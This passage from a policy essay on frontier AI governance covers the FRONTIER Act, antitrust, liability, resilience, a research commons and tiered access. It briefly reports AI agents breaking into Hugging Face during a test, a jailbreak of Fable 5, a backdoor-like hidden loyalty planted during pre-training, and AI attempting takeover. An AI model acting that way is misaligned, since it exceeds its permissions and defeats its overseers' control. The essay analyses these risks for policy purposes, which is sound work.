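Some of these ideas are already before Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. Its duties increase with the size and role of the company, and each tier must also meet the requirements of those below it:

- Companies that only use other companies' AI have the lightest duties, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.
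- Companies that train frontier models must publish information about them, plan for severe risks and report safety incidents.
- "Very large frontier developers", which have higher revenue and spend more on development, must also undergo continuing assessments by licensed private verifiers, according to BillTrack50.

According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the bill's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, less than 0.1% of the $500 billion that critics say Anthropic has committed to computing deals. The bill also requires a yearly report to Congress on whether the verifiers are independent of the AI industry. The report would help expose capture, but it would not by itself stop a company from choosing a lenient verifier.

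The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The Hugging Face attack did far less harm than that. To stop OpenAI's tests, the secretary would have had to show that something much worse was about to happen.

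Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports licensed verifiers, therefore wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their precautions earlier. Amodei's proposal goes further, because regulators could block a model that failed its tests even if no disaster was imminent. A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

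An earlier power would also be easier to abuse. The FRONTIER Act gives its emergency power to the head of the same department that restricted Fable 5 in June without publishing a standard. A definition written into law would at least give a court something to check an emergency order against.

The bill would also override state laws on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says this would affect frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed the bill and verification then worked badly, states would be less able to try something else. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December.

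### Whether the companies need antitrust relief

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, including agreements between competitors that do nothing but limit output. A joint promise to stop training models could count as an agreement of that kind.

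A safety motive may not make such a promise legal under antitrust law. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court might treat frontier AI differently if it accepted that the danger was catastrophic and affected people who weren't customers, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

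The risk depends heavily on what the companies do, as Felstead and Holland & Knight explain:

| What the companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| One company slows down by itself | Little, because it has made no agreement |
| Each company admits outside evaluators | Little, because it need not coordinate with rivals |
| Companies share warnings about attacks | Low |
| Each company hires the same auditor, whose tests can trigger pauses at several companies | Uncertain |
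| Competitors formally agree to pause | High |
| A statute orders every company to pause | Little, because they are obeying the law |

Most of Amodei's plan therefore needs no waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, which OpenAI had already been doing for weeks. Antitrust officials had also previously said that companies may share information about cybersecurity. Clearer guidance would still help. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) points out that the Biden administration withdrew guidelines describing safe forms of joint research. The two agencies are now considering new ones.

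Firm commitments, inspections and penalties would make a binding agreement to slow down effective, but they would also prove that the competitors had made an agreement. A promise from federal officials not to sue would not be enough, since state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue, and a successful private plaintiff can collect three times its losses.

Full protection would therefore normally require an act of Congress. But if Congress has to act anyway, it could impose the speed limit itself, which would bind companies that refused to join and leave little need for an exemption. This is the best argument against the claim that antitrust relief is necessary. Amodei replies that laws take time and AI is advancing quickly, so companies should also coordinate voluntarily in the meantime.

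An existing law, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, might provide antitrust relief. It gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether a slowdown in AI development would qualify.

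Smaller companies worry about who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Congress could address much of Gomez's objection by publishing any agreement, sending officials to the meetings, admitting smaller developers and setting an expiry date. It could also forbid the companies from discussing prices or customers.

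### Liability and the White House accord

Liability law would make companies pay for the harm they cause and let each choose its own pace. It needs no antitrust waiver, and it applies to careless rivals as well as careful companies. Representative Ro Khanna wants civil liability and criminal penalties for AI that does illegal things, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Amodei agrees that companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed safety regulations, but he says liability is not enough without regulation.

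An AI company that lowered its safeguards to match a rival's could still lose in court, because following common industry practice is not necessarily a defence. In 1932 a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, although most of its competitors did not supply them either.

Liability is a good alternative for ordinary harms, but it works much less well for the catastrophes that Amodei uses to justify coordination. Suppose an early launch would earn a company $20 billion but carry a 1% chance of $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, five times the gain. If the company is worth only $1 trillion, it cannot pay more than that, so its expected loss is $10 billion and the launch still looks profitable. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller accidents, but no insurer could cover $10 trillion.

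The White House introduced a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to Amodei, it called for industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The company audits that got new dates in December are part of the accord.

The accord could begin sooner than a statute, and companies can carry out audits without agreeing to limit their output. Any promise about the pace of AI development would be riskier, because official encouragement does not protect companies from antitrust suits. The Supreme Court said this in 1940, in a case against oil companies that had conspired to raise petrol prices.

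A voluntary accord also does little to restrain the company that most needs it, which can refuse to sign or can leave when keeping its promises would hurt its business. Amodei himself says that one company's failure to comply could endanger the public, and he wants binding rules for that reason. The audits will provide some early evidence of how well companies keep voluntary promises, but those promises will be harder to keep when an auditor tells a company to delay a model that its competitors are about to match.

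## Alternatives that spread access or control

People who reject concentrated control still have to explain how they would address the dangers. Some would make society harder to harm, so it matters less who has the technology. Others would pay for public research at the frontier, keep several developers in business under regulation, or open restricted models to anyone who meets published criteria. These proposals need the same evidence as the restrictions they would replace.

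### Making society harder to harm

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI policy should centre on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They contrast this with nonproliferation, limiting how many people or organisations can get powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open weights.

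They argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce because the methods for building AI are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that it is brittle, because a society that relied on secrecy has no other defence ready if someone leaks a model's weights. And when many products depend on a few models, one flaw exposes them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

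Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. They expect three to help however AI develops: protecting institutions such as the free press, building up technical expertise in government, and direct defences such as early warning systems. The fourth group includes open model releases, more competition, and several regulators instead of one. They concede that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would therefore proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, although they could not reverse an open release.

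They accept that risk partly because they expect a badly behaved system to fail at minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face weakens this argument, because OpenAI's agents broke in during a test, before any customer had trusted them with anything.

In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the two accept that restricting access might help in the short run, but think it would gain only a few months. They also explain that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and companies to work together, whereas a president can restrict a company with an order. This difficulty weakens their own case, because under the trade-law test described earlier, a milder measure counts only if it is reasonably available, and a programme that governments keep failing to carry out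 may not be.

#### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, combines resilience with a limited form of restriction. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes the frontier, which costs more to reach each year, from a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Once someone achieves such a capability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. A rule about the frontier can therefore target a few enormous data centres, while a rule about a fixed capability has to cover more and more machines, as if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough.

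Toner therefore treats the delay as preparation time. An "adaptation buffer" is the period between when people can clearly see a dangerous capability coming and when it becomes widely available. Developers can lengthen it by keeping new weights private for a while, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting better. If open models follow closed ones by four months, and tests give six months' warning before the closed model arrives, the buffer is ten months.

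Forecasting what open models will be able to do may soon matter more than withholding closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of task they can complete. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This extrapolation is crude, and Mozilla promotes open AI, but a plan that depends on a long gap would still be risky.

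Toner warns that very fast progress could defeat her strategy, for instance if a new technique suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to this, since it differed from the much weaker GLM-5.2 only in its later training. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less hopeful that society could adapt to an AI that tried to take control, and thinks restrictions on frontier AI might help in that case.

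#### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, wants to speed up protective technology without giving more power to central authorities. The title of his essay, *d/acc* (2025), is short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He thinks the two aims support each other, because people who cannot easily defend themselves turn to a strong protector, who may never give up power. He adds that a central authority may itself cause a disaster or handle one badly, and cites the World Health Organization's long failure to acknowledge that Covid was airborne.

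The objection he found most compelling is that superintelligence may arrive before the defences do. He would first rely on legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If that were not enough, he would add a "soft pause", intended to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would be built to stop working unless three major international bodies all signed an approval each week.

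One approval would cover every such chip or none, so the signatories could not exempt a favoured army. This protects against favouritism better than most of the legal schemes described above. But any signatory could block approval for the whole industry, and everyone would have to trust the chipmakers not to build in a way to bypass the lock. Buterin calls the pause a stopgap, because a laptop five years from now will probably be able to do what needs a supercomputer today.

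### Cyber defence and biological defence

Resilience has worked best in computer security. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools, available for anyone to download, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. These tools helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had deeper access to their own systems. This happened without restrictions on the tools, though in the early years teenagers took down major websites.

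That history is encouraging for organisations with paid engineers, as Mozilla's quick repairs to Firefox showed, but less so for everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. They want governments to fund AI-assisted security testing for these institutions and rewards for outsiders who report flaws.

Money for testing will not be enough where nobody can repair the equipment. If the manufacturer of an old scanner never wrote a fix, a hospital can still isolate the scanner from the internet, keep backups and rehearse working on paper. These precautions limit the damage even if an attacker gets in. Hospitals have a year or so at most to prepare if open models match OpenAI's Astra during 2027, as Haigh expects.

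Biology is harder to defend because human bodies can't be patched like software. But an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so defenders can intervene at several points. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for ways round the checks. Toner adds vaccines and antivirals that work against many viruses, better disease monitoring, and stockpiles of protective equipment. These measures would also help against natural outbreaks and attackers who do not use AI.

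Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042, when widespread air filtering has already reduced transmission. The outbreak ends because 60% of people wear masks when a pocket air tester detects the virus and stay at home if they are infected. In a simple model where each infected person would normally infect *R* others and a fraction *f* of the population neither catches the disease nor passes it on, the outbreak shrinks when *R*(1 − *f*) is below 1. Protecting 60% of people would therefore stop any disease with an *R* below 2.5, or below 5 if filters halve transmission.

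Measles has an *R* of roughly 15 in a population without immunity. Even with the filters, 87% of people would need complete protection to stop a disease that infectious. A skilled attacker could choose a pathogen that spreads easily or has a long incubation period, while defenders have to install filters before they know which pathogen they will face. Resilience could still save many lives in such an attack, but that does not show that society could safely give everyone an AI able to design the pathogen. Bengio and colleagues also found little concrete evidence of how well most such defences work.

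### A public research commons

Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, wants an institution where researchers from many universities could work on frontier AI without joining a private company. It would need the best available models, engineers to support the research, and computing power on the scale of that at the leading laboratories. Governments, philanthropists and companies would share the cost.

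He has put in $100 million of his own money through the Laude Institute, which Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025) describes as a nonprofit with a public benefit corporation. Heath's *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the institute had funded 15 research teams and was also backing larger "Moonshot" labs. McKay's *Databricks Co-founder Launches Laude Institute, Stakes His Own $100 Million* reports that, as its first grant, the institute promised $3 million a year from 2027 for an AI laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley.

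Konwinski admits that even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest laboratories. He puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions, so his donation would cover at most a tenth of that. Harvard's Kempner Institute has one of the strongest academic clusters, with about 1,100 AI chips, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). Toner says the clusters used to train frontier models may contain hundreds of thousands of chips.

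Sharing results would make research money go further. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) describes a new open research cluster backed by $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia. Ai2, a nonprofit laboratory, estimates that exploratory work takes up 82% of some training efforts and the final model the other 18%. If other teams could reuse all of the exploration, they would pay only 18% of the original cost, and $152 million would go as far as about $850 million does without sharing. That is still less than the cost of one frontier model. In practice, teams would reuse only part of the exploration, so the savings would be smaller.

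Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is more optimistic about cost. In *Public Intelligence*, he argues that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot may have trained strong models for less than $10 million each, and that a consortium of technology companies could easily pay for computing on that scale. If $10 million covered only the final training run, Ai2's ratio would bring the total to about $56 million, which the consortium could still afford. But following other developers is cheaper than leading them. Recht has also complained, in a passage quoted in Kelkar's *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history* (2026), that small innovations on small models have no impact. A commons would therefore have to stay fairly close to the frontier to matter, and nobody knows how much that would cost from year to year.

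A commons that published the weights of dangerous models would also create the problem that restricted access is meant to prevent. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, propose institutions that share knowledge without always publishing weights. Researchers at these institutions could study frontier models in secure conditions and advise governments without depending on AI companies. Policymakers now get much of their expertise from the businesses they regulate, so a commons could be useful even if its own models were a year behind the frontier.

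### Several developers and a divided project

Competing developers can check each other, as Amazon did when it reported the jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5. But a rival may have mixed motives, so a government needs its own experts to judge such warnings.

These checks work only while the developers stay fairly close in capability. In the study described earlier, Forethought's Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader sell its rivals the weights of any model that used a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one, a measure that accounts for improvements in algorithms. If the leader's effective computing power grew tenfold each year, rivals could always buy the equivalent of last year's model. No government has tried this, but Hadshar and Davidson think such sales, together with outside oversight and cheap access to the leader's services, could make world domination by one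 developer very unlikely.

They also describe a compromise between one project and several. A single project would do all the pre-training and safety testing, and nothing else. Many companies would adapt the resulting model and sell access to it. Nobody in the country would race to pre-train the largest model, and the project could not use its monopoly to overcharge customers or favour its own products.

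The division protects less well now that later training matters more. GLM-5.3's gains in hacking came from later training, so companies that received a shared model could still race one another to develop dangerous abilities. A hidden loyalty planted during pre-training might also reach every company's version at once. And the project would presumably use its own AI for research, so somebody would have to enforce strict limits on the organisation with the most capable AI in the country.

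AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* proposes separating stages of the AI supply chain. For example, the government might bar cloud companies from building foundation models, or chip designers from investing in AI developers. This would address concentrated power by making it harder for a supplier to favour its own model. It would not make any model safer, so somebody would still have to regulate the danger.

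A commenter on Forethought's study objects that a regulator strict enough to decide who may train which models is itself a form of centralisation. Davidson replies that such a regulator is still very different from one project having sole control of the technology. They do differ, because a regulator can stop a company from training a model but cannot use the model to seize power.

A regulator can also fail to enforce the rules. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that the FRONTIER Act would leave enforcement to one under secretary in the Commerce Department. If that official were not interested, nobody else could enforce the rules, because the bill would override state laws. Where there are several developers, more than one authority therefore needs to oversee them.

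The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes spreading access by attaching a condition to the antitrust relief that companies request. To get it, a developer would have to regularly publish capable open-weight models after independent risk evaluations. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' trade secrets. The institute concedes that few models may meet all these conditions. There could be even fewer as open models become more dangerous.

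### Tiered access with a right of appeal

Some restrictions would be easier to accept if the people they exclude could challenge them. Anthropic has offered three tiers of access since October, but the company still decides who qualifies. Asawa and Gonzalez argue that outside research is not fully impartial while laboratories choose the researchers, decide what they may study and can withdraw access. They want governance standards for these decisions, but do not say how an appeal would work. They compare AI to medicine, where a drug company does not approve its own products.

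A fair system might give everyone a model with full safeguards, give verified defenders a version with fewer, and give a few vetted laboratories the version with the fewest. The criteria for each tier would be public. Rejected applicants would get written reasons and could appeal to a panel that neither the developer nor its competitors controlled. If the full reasons would reveal how the developer detects spies, reviewers with security clearance could read them in private.

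The panel's workload seems manageable. If 200,000 organisations and researchers apply, the developer rejects 10%, and a quarter of those appeal, the panel would have 5,000 cases. At five hours each, they would take 25,000 hours, or full-time work for about 14 people. Speed matters more than cost, because if open models catch up in four to seven months, an applicant who wins an appeal after six months has gained very little. The panel would therefore have to decide most appeals within days or weeks.

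Appeals would correct the developer's mistake when it rejects a legitimate security researcher, but not when it approves a criminal, who will not complain. A panel that heard only complaints might therefore gradually push the developer to admit too many people. The panel could avoid this by also checking a random sample of approvals.

More users also mean more chances of a leak. If each approved organisation had an independent 0.1% chance per year of letting an intruder in, the chance of at least one intrusion in a given year would be 18% with 200 organisations and 86% with 2,000. The developer could still cut off an intruder it noticed, which it could not do with published weights. Tiered access is therefore a reasonable compromise for hacking tools that many defenders need. The case is weaker for a model that could help design a pathogen, because far fewer people need that ability and one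 undetected intruder could do far more harm.

### When central restriction may still be needed

All four approaches face the same serious objection. A superintelligent system might design many weapons, and society would need a defence against every one, because an attacker would need only one that worked. A possible example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules, which human immune systems might not recognise. If preventing it required inspectors to check every biology laboratory and order for supplies, restricting AI might be cheaper and less intrusive.

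Deterrence would be unreliable, because the more holders the AI had, the more likely it would be that one of them did not fear retaliation. Even if good defences were possible, a government would need time to install them, and an AI published too early could not be withdrawn. Competing developers, a research commons and an appeals panel would all still need a rule to keep the most dangerous systems from general release.

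This reply succeeds where policing the materials would cost more than restricting AI. But the comparison changes over time. While only a few data centres can train or run a dangerous system, watching them is probably cheaper than watching every laboratory. Toner explains that a given capability then spreads to cheaper machines. Suppose policing laboratories costs $20 billion a year, while restricting AI costs $2 billion in the first year and doubles every year. Restricting AI is cheaper for the first four years, but costs $32 billion in the fifth.

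A government in that position should restrict AI early and use the time to prepare other defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly presents adaptation as a complement to restriction, and notes that restriction becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. The temporary restriction need not create a monopoly, since the same limit on training or release could apply to several competing companies. If no adequate defence existed by the fifth year, the restriction would have to last longer, and an advocate would have to show that someone could still enforce it.

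### Where the power would go

Each of these proposals gives someone new power, though some spread it much more widely than others:

| Proposal | Who gains power | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Agencies and companies that run the defences | Many separate bodies, each with a narrow job |
| Soft pause | Three signatories and the chipmakers | One approval covers every chip or none |
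| Research commons | Funders and suppliers of computing | Several funders; cash instead of credits |
| Several regulated developers | The regulator | Courts and a second authority |
| Single pre-training project | The project | A ban on selling products; outside inspection |
| Tiered access | The developer and the appeals panel | Public criteria; checks on approvals |

Resilience comes closest to avoiding concentrated control. A company that screens DNA orders can turn away a customer, but it cannot decide who may use AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues include resilience among seven areas where they think government action would have low costs or clear benefits even if the feared dangers never arrived. One of their tests is whether a policy would create a regulator that others could misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.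 Defensive acceleration does less well on this test if it relies on the soft pause.

A regulator for several developers concentrates the power to refuse permission but leaves the ability to use AI with the companies, which is safer than giving both to one body. The single pre-training project would concentrate more power than any other proposal in the table, and its success would depend on whether outsiders could keep it to its narrow job.

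The research commons could move power to the companies it was meant to balance. In October eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in computing credits and software tools to the government's Genesis Mission for science, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. The chip companies Nvidia and AMD accounted for $1.5 billion, or about 62%, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pledged a combined $500 million. Lilly (2026) points out in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* that Nvidia's contribution will lead the next generation of scientists to build mainly on its hardware and software. Nvidia also supplied $77 million of the $152 million behind Ai2's cluster.

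Public money would reduce this dependence if researchers could spend it on any supplier's chips. Universities could also share the machines they already have. In September, the National Science Foundation announced a centre to coordinate shared computing, data and models. Klosowski (2026), in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, suggests that institutions lend each other spare capacity under agreements that specify what each gets in return. Such sharing would let a university test one developer's claims without asking another developer for credits, though it would not produce a frontier model.

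Someone would still have to choose which projects to fund. Buterin proposes "deep funding", in which jurors each answer a few narrow questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models then estimate the remaining answers, and the combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers determines how to divide the money. This process would be harder to corrupt than a small committee. But jurors can judge only what a project has disclosed, so a commons that kept its most dangerous research private would need another way to fund that research.
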